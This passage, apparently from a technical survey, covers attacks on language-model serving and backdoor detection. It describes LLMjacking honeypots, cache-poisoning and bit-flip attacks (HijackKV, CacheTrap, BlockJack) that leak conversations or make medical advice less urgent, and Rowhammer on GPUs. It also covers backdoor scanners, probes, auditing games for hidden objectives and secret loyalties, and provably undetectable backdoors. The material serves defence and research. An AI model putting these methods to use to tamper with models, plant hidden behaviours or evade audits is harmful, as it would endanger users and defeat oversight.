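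Other evidence comes from honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attackers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 in a campaign against exposed models and tools. These were attacks on decoys, so 35,000 isn't a count of victims. The attackers resold access through a website, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoys that imitated a wider range of AI software, including Ollama, a program for running models locally. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists credential theft, cryptocurrency mining, command execution and prompt injection among the results.

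LiteLLM, which appears in both accounts of Wiz's decoys, is a gateway that passes requests from applications to models. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed attacks on a flaw in it, CVE-2026-42271, which version 1.83.7 fixes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the flaw lets any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway, and that an attacker who also exploits the Starlette flaw needs no key. The gateway holds keys for the models, which criminals could use to resell access. Someone who controls it could also rewrite the text that passes through, but couldn't access hidden states, because the gateway doesn't hold the weights.

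Resellers have a reason to leave the models unchanged, since their customers are paying for a model that works. An intruder who wants to influence what a company's users read may have reason to change the model, but would also want to avoid attention, so the known cases probably over-represent attackers whose activities show up on a bill.

Stolen access can still lead to tampering elsewhere. According to the Russian news feed that carried *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, an attacker used credentials exposed in the Fireworks breach to publish a malicious extension for the code editor Cursor. As far as the report shows, the attacker did not alter the models.

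### Insiders and dishonest providers

An employee who manages a company's inference servers can already do most of what an intruder would want to do. Loading adapters and updating weights may be part of their job, so a malicious update can look routine in the logs. Banerjee and Aarne's concern about insiders who swap models applies to such employees too, and a swap in memory would leave no substituted file for investigators to find.

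A hosting provider has even more freedom, because it doesn't have to break in, and it decides what software runs and what customers can learn about it. It could serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises, a compressed version, or one with altered weights. The most obvious motive is to save money. Substituting a cheaper model is fraud, but it doesn't mean that the provider has planted anything malicious in the model.

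Some providers sell altered models openly. NEAR AI announced abliterated models for cybersecurity work in October 2026, and customers who choose one know that its refusals have been removed. A dishonest provider could make the same change without telling anyone. Its customers would see only the replies and might attribute any difference to the model's ordinary variation.

To detect tampering, customers of an open-weight model can compare the provider's replies with those from a trusted copy or another provider. This works best when the change affects everyone. A provider could use a separate adapter or steering vector for each request, which would let it alter the model for only one customer or for only some requests. If it altered one in every hundred requests at random, a customer who checked 100 replies would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the altered ones.

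Providers also have reasons not to tamper with the model. Discovery could destroy a business that depends on trust, and a provider that wants to influence replies can add a hidden instruction with much less work. Running the engine in protected hardware, with attestation, makes it harder for the provider to make secret changes, though it didn't keep the attacker out at NEAR AI.

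## Corrupting the cache and memory of a running model

Researchers have also looked for ways to alter a running model without breaking into the server, for example by using an ordinary customer account or a program that shares the victim's hardware. Much of this work targets the KV cache, and the rest targets the weights or the memory chips.

### How an engine finds a request's cached text

The KV cache grows with every token, and the final length of a conversation is unpredictable. vLLM therefore divides the cache into small blocks, of 16 tokens for example, and gives a request another block whenever it fills the last one. A request's blocks can lie anywhere in the cache, so the engine keeps a block table in which each request has a row listing its block numbers in order.

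If we count tokens from 0, the keys and values for token $p$ of request $u$ are in slot $p \bmod 16$ of block

$$b = T_u\big[\lfloor p/16\rfloor\big]$$

where $T_u$ is the request's row in the table and its entries also count from 0.

Suppose Alice and Bob each send a 32-token request to the same server.

| Request | Tokens 0–15 | Tokens 16–31 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Block 3 | Block 4 |
| Bob | Block 6 | Block 5 |

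To read Alice's token 20, the engine takes the second entry in her row, because 20/16 rounds down to 1, and goes to slot 4 of block 4. If a fault flips one bit of that entry, changing it from 4 (binary 100) to 5 (binary 101), the engine goes to slot 4 of block 5, which holds Bob's token 20. The model then writes Alice's reply from the first half of her request and the second half of Bob's. The engine reports no error, because 5 is a valid block number.

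An attacker may receive a reply that reveals what another user wrote, or can use their own text to shape the answer another user receives. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated both attacks.

Other attacks work through the cached keys and values without changing the table. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) overwrite the cached keys and values in an attack called History Swapping. *CacheTrap* flips a single bit in the cache. In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) get the engine itself to store misleading values.

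| Attack | What changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| History Swapping (November 2025) | A long run of cached keys and values | Permission to read and write the cache |
| CacheTrap (November 2025) | One bit of a cached value | The model's architecture, and a memory fault in the right place |
| HijackKV (July 2026) | The values that the engine stores for a shared document | An ordinary account on a service that reuses cached text in a particular way |
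| BlockJack (November 2026) | One entry in the block table | An ordinary account, the service's public settings, and a memory fault in the right place |

### Replacing part of the model's history

Ganesh and colleagues asked Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to explain how to make espresso. Partway through the answer, they replaced the most recent 25% to 75% of the cache with entries from an explanation of the life cycle of a star. The answer changed topic in 64 of 324 runs, and only when they replaced the entries at every layer. Their design implies 108 such runs, so replacing entries at every layer changed the topic about 59% of the time. In some of the other runs, the text became repetitive.

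Even after a long passage about stars, the model usually ended its answer with a table of coffee variables. It had apparently planned the table early in the answer, and the part of the cache that the attack did not change still held that plan.

The experiment used one pair of topics, so the 59% may not apply to other pairs. As with steering, an attacker with this much access could usually rewrite the prompt or the reply with less effort. The method makes more sense where a service stores its cache on another machine or sends it over an internal connection, because an attacker might get access to the cache without getting access to the engine.

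### Poisoning a document that other people use

HijackKV needs no special access. It exploits the reuse of stored keys and values when several requests contain the same text. The usual method, prefix caching, reuses them only if everything before the text is also identical, so they are exactly what the model would have computed. Some newer systems, including LMCache, can also reuse a passage's keys and values when the passage appears after different text. This saves more computation, but those keys and values depend on what came before the passage, so the stored copy is influenced by the prompt in which the passage first appeared.

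The attacker sends the service a document that other customers are likely to use, such as a company's FAQ, with an optimised string in front. The string influences the document's keys and values, which the engine stores. When another customer sends the same document with a question, the engine may reuse those keys and values, even though the customer's prompt contains nothing from the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models of about 8 billion parameters, with 200 questions from each of four datasets. The models gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, dataset and caching method. The average was about 90%, calculated from the published results. The paper's headline figure of 94% appears to count any change in the answer. In a smaller comparison, putting plain false information in front of the document worked only 23.5% of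 the time.

A string optimised on Llama-3.1-8B also affected Llama-3.3-70B, changing about three-quarters of its answers but producing the chosen answer only about 37% of the time.

The attacker has to anticipate the question, because each string is designed to produce one wrong answer. Rewording the question made little difference, however. The tests also assumed that the attacker's copy of the document reached the cache first. Zhang and colleagues think the attack suits moderately popular documents, such as those shared within a company, because popular documents are likely to be cached already and unpopular ones are less likely to come up again.

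Recomputing part of a reused passage weakens the attack. When the engine recomputed half of it, the success rate fell to between 31% and 49%, depending on how the engine chose which tokens to recompute. In a separate test, recomputing 80% lowered the rate to 11.5%, but with 3.5 times the overhead of recomputing 20%, which loses much of the benefit of reuse. Operators can avoid this attack by using ordinary prefix caching or by not sharing reused passages between customers.

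### Rowhammer

CacheTrap and BlockJack both require the attacker to change memory that belongs to another program. The Rowhammer attack can do this without permission to write to that memory. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, it disturbs the rows next to it, and a weak cell may lose enough charge for its bit to flip before the next refresh. The program accesses only its own memory, so the normal protections between programs don't stop it.

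Newer chips are designed to detect unusually heavy use of a memory row and refresh its neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around this. A harder problem for attackers is that only some cells are weak enough to flip, so they have to find one and get the victim's data stored in it.

### One bit in a cached value

CacheTrap tested the effect of flipping a single bit in the cache of five open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions or sort questions into categories. One well-placed flip made the model pick the attacker's chosen answer at least 97% of the time for every model, dataset and answer. Positions found on the public version of a model also worked on fine-tuned versions, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights.

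These tests have the model pick one answer from a short list, so they don't show that a single flip could make it write a particular sentence or follow an instruction. The attacker must also cause a new fault for each request.

The evidence that this works on real hardware is disputed. *CacheTrap* reports physically flipping the target bit on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, and getting the chosen answer every time. Wang and colleagues describe the same hardware work only as a separate reproduction of an earlier bit-flip test.

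### What BlockJack did to medical advice

Flipping a bit in a cached value or a weight usually does little unless the attacker has picked the position carefully. But every entry in the block table matters, because a wrong one makes the engine read cached values from the wrong text. Wang and colleagues measured the consequences by simulating such faults, writing wrong entries directly into vLLM's table.

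In the test for leaks, Bob, the victim, told a medical assistant that he had stage 2 lung cancer, and Mallory, the attacker, asked about flu. After one entry was changed, the reply to Mallory discussed lung cancer treatment. Changing a single entry exposed the victim's context in all seven models tested, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some wrong entries were not useful, such as one that pointed to the formatting at the end of Bob's prompt and reduced the reply to a single word.

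In the second test, which was about altered answers, Wang and colleagues took 248 descriptions of symptoms from real patients' messages and paired each with an attacker's query about a harmless version of the same complaint. In one example, the model normally advised a patient with crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats to seek help immediately. When the attacker's text replaced those symptoms, the model suggested reflux or muscle strain and a routine appointment.

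Five language models judged whether each altered reply recommended less urgent care than the original while still fitting the patient's question. The table gives the lowest and highest share of replies that met both conditions across the five judges.

| Model | Less urgent advice that still fitted the question |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 30.2–41.1% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 29.0–38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6–37.7% |
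| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.2–28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1–26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1–19.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.2–31.9% |

The judges disagreed most about the smallest Llama model, where the highest share is six times the lowest. Wang and colleagues checked the judges on 700 pairs of questions and replies, and the judges caught 89% to 99% of replies written for a patient with a different complaint. Such replies are easier to notice than replies about a milder form of the same complaint, and the check did not measure how well the judges rate urgency. The Gemma models seem more vulnerable than the Llama models, since the judges mostly agreed on the ranking, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

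Part of the effect probably comes from losing the patient's symptoms, regardless of what replaces them. When the attacker asked about a different harmless complaint, the advice became less urgent almost as often, but fewer replies fitted the patient's question. The attacker's wording still mattered, since the share of less urgent replies fell by 8 to 13 percentage points when the attacker described a somewhat more serious version of the same complaint.

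### From simulated faults to real ones

Wang and colleagues also produced the fault with Rowhammer. They ran the CPU version of vLLM, with Llama-3.2-1B, on a desktop machine whose DDR4 memory they knew to be susceptible. Each attempt lasted up to 90 minutes. The attack leaked the victim's context in 3 of 10 attempts and altered the victim's answer in 8 of 10. An attempt counted as a success if an expected marker appeared in the reply, so these results don't measure how often real faults would produce bad medical advice.

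The bit flips were real, but the researchers used a privileged program to put the block table on a weak part of memory, and they paused vLLM during the hammering. A real attacker would have neither advantage. Without the privileged program, the researchers placed the table successfully in 36 of 302 attempts. Each attempt took several minutes, and a failure meant restarting the whole process.

The full attack wasn't attempted on a graphics card. When vLLM runs on one, it now keeps the block table there by default for many models.

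The evidence for SGLang and for Sonar, an engine derived from vLLM, comes entirely from simulated faults in one small model. Sonar behaved like vLLM. SGLang records a position for every token. In one configuration, a single wrong entry redirected 16 tokens, while in another, a full redirection took 16 wrong entries, although eight were enough to reveal the diagnosis.

### The patches

Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang on 15 September 2026 and to Sonar's on 24 September. The vLLM team confirmed it as a vulnerability a week after receiving the report, and Sonar's maintainer reproduced it on 10 November. The problem differs from the software flaws that let intruders into inference servers, because the code works as its developers intended but, like most programs, does not check that its own memory is correct.

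vLLM and Sonar have proposed patches that keep a second record of the blocks assigned to each request. Before using an entry in the block table, the engine compares it with this record and rejects a mismatch. Both patches stopped every corrupted entry that Wang and colleagues tried, and normal requests still ran properly. The check adds work during inference, but they give no figure for the slowdown. They mention no patch for SGLang.

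The check protects only the table, so it wouldn't catch a flipped bit in a cached value or in the weights. Operators can also run a separate copy of the engine for each customer. A wrong block number then can't lead to another customer's text, but operators can no longer process different customers' requests together or share cached text between them.

### Flipping bits in the weights

A flipped bit in the weights affects every request until the engine reloads the model, and an attestation report of the software would not normally reveal it.

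Wang and colleagues summarise two demonstrations on real hardware. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) used Rowhammer on a graphics card's memory to make safety-trained models comply with harmful requests, with at most 25 bit flips according to its title. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) used Rowhammer on ordinary memory to make a model give the attacker's answers to selected prompts. The first attack changes a general tendency of the model, much as abliteration does, while the second is closer to a backdoor because it affects only certain inputs.

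According to *CacheTrap*, attacks of this type usually require the model's weights and some data to work out which bits matter. That is a serious obstacle with a private model but a minor one with an open-weight model, which anyone can study in advance.

### Attacks on graphics memory

Large models usually run on GPUs, so these attacks matter most if Rowhammer works on GPU memory. Researchers first showed in 2025 that it does. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attack with four earlier ones on the same card, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory.

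| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | What the researchers did with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Made machine-learning models less accurate |
| GeForge | 18 | Took control of the host computer |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took control of the host computer |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took control of the host computer |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashed the GPU and took control of the host computer, even with error correction on |

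On the same card, GPUThor produced about 7,000 times more bit flips than GPUHammer and 150 times more than GDDRHammer. Its headline figure of up to 23,500 times more compares its result on the A5000 with GPUHammer's on the A6000. Lin and colleagues also found between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on the A4000, A4500 and A5000.

The attacks that took control of the computer worked much like BlockJack. They corrupted the tables that the GPU uses to find a program's memory, which let the attacker read and write other programs' memory and eventually gain full administrator rights. GeForge and GDDRHammer required the computer's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, to be switched off.

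A few bit flips in the GPU's tables could be more useful to an attacker than the same number in a model's weights, because they could give the attacker administrator rights on the host, and so the same powers as an intruder on the inference server.

### Error-correcting memory

According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's main advice against the earlier attacks was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can check it for errors. The version on these cards can repair one wrong bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two. If three are wrong, it may repair the data incorrectly and report no error.

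Error correction was enough when flips were rare, because two seldom fell in the same group. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three, across four cards. They then turned error correction on for the A6000 and caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. At the recovery times reported for cloud machines, a sustained attack would keep the GPU offline almost a quarter of the time.

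They also gained administrator rights on the host with error correction enabled. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after detecting a double error, and the corrupted data remained usable during that time. This version required the IOMMU to be off. Another version, which used a triple error, worked with the IOMMU on, but they found only one suitable error. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to run.

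Error correction is still worth having because it repairs the single bit flips on which CacheTrap depends, so an attacker must find much rarer combinations of flips. It takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and slows some programs by up to 10%. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter on these cards becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings private until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and better protection inside the memory chips, which owners can't add to existing cards.

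### Who could carry out these attacks

All of these results come from laboratories, and none of the papers reports an attack on a real service. For most outsiders, the hardest condition to meet is sharing hardware with the victim, because a customer who only sends prompts can't run a program on the model's server. BlockJack's attacker needs both an account with the service and a program on the same physical machine. Some cloud companies let customers share a machine or take turns on one GPU, but an operator who rents whole machines for a single model avoids most of this risk.

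The attacker must also know where the victim's data is. On a newly started vLLM server, someone who knows the settings can predict which blocks a request will get. The prediction method Wang and colleagues describe stops working once the server has used every block at least once. A fault may then expose or alter a conversation other than the victim's, or do nothing useful. Wang and colleagues started with a fresh server each time they ran their physical attack.

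GPUThor's attack with error correction enabled assumed that only one customer was using the machine. It showed that a program with limited privileges could take over the computer, but not that one customer could use the attack against another.

Vulnerability to bit flips depends heavily on the type of GPU. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the memory in NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which many data centres use for large models. They also found none on cards with GDDR6X or on newer cards with GDDR6. They don't claim these cards are immune, and a better hammering method has already raised the number of flips on the A6000 from a handful to many thousands.

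But some cloud companies rent out vulnerable cards. Lin and colleagues tested the A4000, A4500 and A5000 through a cloud provider whose customers could not turn on error correction. Smaller open-weight models run easily on these cards, so a company that serves one from a shared machine has more reason to worry than one that rents a whole server of H100s.

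## Testing models and adapters for planted behaviour

Anyone who downloads a model or adapter can inspect all of its weights, but a backdoor in those weights isn't written as readable code, so testers have to rely on indirect evidence.

A test's detection rate is the share of poisoned models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags. Many tests produce a score, and the tester chooses the threshold for flagging a model. For such tests, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every poisoned model scored higher than every clean one.

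### Trying many inputs

Lelle designed a behavioural test for the poisoned security filters described earlier, which pass a prompt injection as harmless when the trigger comes before it. The tester takes injections that the filter should catch, puts a prefix in front of each, and records the share $r_p$ that gets through with prefix $p$. After trying $m$ prefixes, the tester calculates two numbers:

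$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} r_p, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \text{mean}$$

A large gap between the best prefix and the average means that one prefix works far better than the rest, as a narrow trigger would. A high mean suggests a backdoor that many prefixes set off. With one adapter trained on 15 poisoned examples, 28% of the injections succeeded with the best of 21 prefixes and 7% with the average prefix, a gap of 0.21. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.02.

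The full test covered 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones.

| Prefixes tried | Poisoned adapters found by gap | Poisoned adapters found by mean |
|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, including five close relatives of the trigger but not the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, with neither the trigger nor its relatives | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The test flagged none of the four clean adapters, but it couldn't have, because Lelle had set the thresholds just above their scores. In a later part of the study, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, so the test would have flagged it. The same thresholds worked on two other base models, where the test flagged all nine poisoned adapters and neither of the two clean ones.

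The test did worse on the trigger made of everyday words. Without related prefixes, the gap couldn't separate the three poisoned adapters from a clean one. The mean flagged two of the three, and the third was at the threshold.

This method needs some clean adapters to set the thresholds, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the suspect adapter. The tester also has to define what counts as a bad answer, which is easy for a filter with two labels but hard for a chat model, because it can go wrong in so many ways.

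*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests whether feeding each reply back to the model as its next prompt can lead the conversation to the trigger, without anyone having to choose prefixes. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 7.0%. Some backdoored models also degenerated into repetitive text, which the clean models never did, so odd behaviour may be a useful warning even when the trigger never appears.

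### Measuring the weights

A tester can examine an adapter without running it. Lelle's second test calculates how much the adapter changes each weight matrix. If the change to matrix $m$ is $B_mA_m$, its size is

$$s_m = \frac{\|B_mA_m\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}}$$

The numerator is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the dimensions of the matrix, so $s_m$ is the root-mean-square change per weight. The adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B change 196 matrices, and the test uses the standard deviation of the resulting 196 values of $s_m$.

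| Base model and rank | Poisoned / clean adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 16 | 30 / 4 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 8 | 3 / 3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 32 | 3 / 3 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, rank 16 | 3 / 3 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rank 16 | 19 / 4 | 0.65 |

On the small Qwen model, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, but the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one. The threshold also depends on rank, and the one for rank 16 would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. On Llama, the average change separated the two groups, but the standard deviation did not. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the best statistic caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without false alarms, because the random starting point of training affected the scores more than the poisoning did.

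The statistic may not measure backdoors. One adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on five poisoned examples, scored higher than every adapter trained on 15 or 20, even though its trigger did nothing. The score probably reflects some other effect of the extra examples on training. Harmless differences between adapters might also raise it, and Lelle's clean adapters all had the same training data, unlike those on a public hub.

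PEFTGuard, which Sun, Cong and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the single statistic with a classifier trained on the weights of known clean and poisoned adapters. The researchers built a collection of 13,300 adapters and report detection accuracy of nearly 100% in most cases, including on some attacks, adapter types and ranks that the classifier had not seen in training. The tester needs a large labelled collection but no clean version of the suspect adapter. Accuracy may be lower on the adapters people share, which are much more varied than those the researchers made.

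*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a test for identifying the trigger from the weights alone, without a labelled collection. On two small models, the test's top-ranked candidate in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker trained the model to defeat the test, the test found neither of two backdoors, and both still worked every time.

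### Reconstructing the trigger

A working trigger is much stronger evidence than an unusual score, because anyone can check it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that looks for triggers in what a model has memorised.

In the first of its four steps, the scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its tokens. Given only these markers, a model often produces text from its fine-tuning data, and backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples with the trigger included. In the second step, the scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur.

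Third, it puts each candidate fragment $x$ in front of ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low total suggests a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when tokens in the prompt pay little attention to the fragment, because backdoored models seem to process a trigger largely on its own. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model becomes unusually certain about its next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it falls to about 0.24. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the fragment makes the model's normal reply unlikely.

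In the last step, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that make the model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that make it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner doesn't need a clean reference model. The next table compares it with two earlier scanners on the fixed-sentence backdoors.

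| Base model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The comparison is rough because BAIT's rates don't match the stated number of models. For example, 92.3% is 12 out of 13, and no whole number out of 12 gives that figure. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the other scanners themselves and trained 45 of the 47 poisoned models.

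The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step uses one score for repeated text and another for insecure code. Someone looking for biased recommendations or password theft would have to add a score for that behaviour.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this assumption on a model whose trigger is a subject discussed in a particular tone. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor. This test was simpler than running the full scanner, but it suggests that fixed phrases are much easier to recover than themes. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes reconstructing themes from a model's internals in toy examples but failing to do so in more realistic ones.

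*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on a larger scale, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester knew which behaviour to look for but had no training data or clean reference. Three gradient-search methods, including GCG, never found a planted trigger, but they did find strings that broke the model's refusals as ordinary jailbreaks do.

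A simpler method added about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger belonged. A real tester could try every token individually, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases.

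The ranking can also be misleading. On one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens led to harmful answers at least 53% of the time, so a high score did not prove a token was a trigger. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false candidates by measuring how each one changed the link between the model's weights and its refusals. They don't report a false-alarm rate for this filter, and they give its cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another. They add that a model so easy to break is suspect even if no one finds a trigger.

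### Probes on the hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states while the model runs. The simplest kind works like the refusal reading in the earlier three-number example, but its direction separates suspicious text from ordinary text.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the company's sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.99, even for probes built from generic pairs of texts that didn't contain the trigger. The probes didn't need a clean reference model. But an AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at a given threshold, and a service handling millions of requests would need that rate to be very low.

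Features from sparse autoencoders can serve the same purpose. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them to distinguish almost perfectly between prompts with a trigger and similar prompts without it. The researchers knew the triggers and used them to choose the features, which someone testing a stranger's model couldn't do. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the planted behaviour.

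Probes detect a backdoor when it activates, so they miss it if the trigger doesn't appear during testing. They are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving it beforehand.

A tester could instead compare the model's hidden states on ordinary inputs with those of a trusted original. To evade this test, an attacker might train the backdoored model to keep its hidden states close to the original's on such inputs. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, the average success of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined.

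### Auditing games

These tests mostly look for a trigger, but a planted goal may not have one. Auditing games test whether investigators can find such a goal. One team trains a model with a hidden objective, and others try to work out what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with the model they had trained to exploit automated scorers. Three of the four teams identified the model's objective, and all three had access to its weights and training data. The team that failed could only send prompts. Someone who downloads a model has the weights but usually not the training data.

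Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including secret political loyalties, that direct questions don't reveal. An AI investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well by themselves did little to help the investigator. Success also varied with how the developers had trained the behaviour into the model. In Lamerton and Roger's paper, narrow secret loyalties also got past black-box audits.

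The original game used a single model with a planted behaviour, so its result gives no false-alarm rate. Screening ordinary models is harder in this respect, because an investigator who examines thousands of them will find many strange habits that nobody planted.

### Asking the model about injected vectors

An attacker who steers a running model leaves the weights unchanged, so tests of the downloaded file won't detect the steering. The model's own reports might reveal it.

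In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested whether models can detect a concept injected into their hidden states. He made a vector for each concept by recording the hidden states for a word and subtracting the average for other words. He then added the vector to the model's hidden states while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic's production models almost never reported an injection when there wasn't one.

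Training makes models much better at detecting injections. *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0.4% to 85% on concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms in 60 trials. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models, the best of which detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms on the clean controls. However, detection was poor for vectors made by sufficiently different methods, and the trained models were easier to steer than the originals.

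This isn't yet a defence, because someone has to ask the model the question during the attack, and an intruder who controls the server can change the answer or add a second vector that suppresses it. The experiments also used vectors chosen by researchers who weren't trying to avoid detection. At best, a trained model might give an honest operator an extra warning about a steering file obtained from someone else.

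### Backdoors that appear after testing

A backdoored model can pass a test if its backdoor only works after the model is customised. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a 2026 attack on vision models. The backdoor works only when the image contains a trigger and the victim has adapted the model through prompt learning, which customises a model without retraining all of it. Before customisation, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time in one test, the same as in a clean model. Afterwards, it succeeded close to 99% of the time.

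The researchers tried six defences. Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six poisoned models as clean. MNTD detected the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. CLP suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too badly for it to be usable, and D-BR did not remove the backdoor. Help Net Security gives no separate result for the sixth defence, NAD.

BadBone works only if the attacker guesses roughly what the victim will use the model for and the victim customises it in the expected way. Its results don't show that it would work on language models. MergeBackdoor does raise the same problem for language models, because its backdoor appears only after someone merges the separate components. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks made at another.

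### Backdoors that no test could find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature, gives the attacker's output if it finds one, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. A tester without the secret key can't feasibly make a valid signature, and so can't feasibly find an input on which the two models differ.

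That proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester can only send inputs. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. A second proof applies even when the tester has the weights and the training data, but only to certain simple models that rely on random numbers fixed before training. It does not cover transformers trained in the usual way. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly distorted distribution, and telling that distribution from the intended one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

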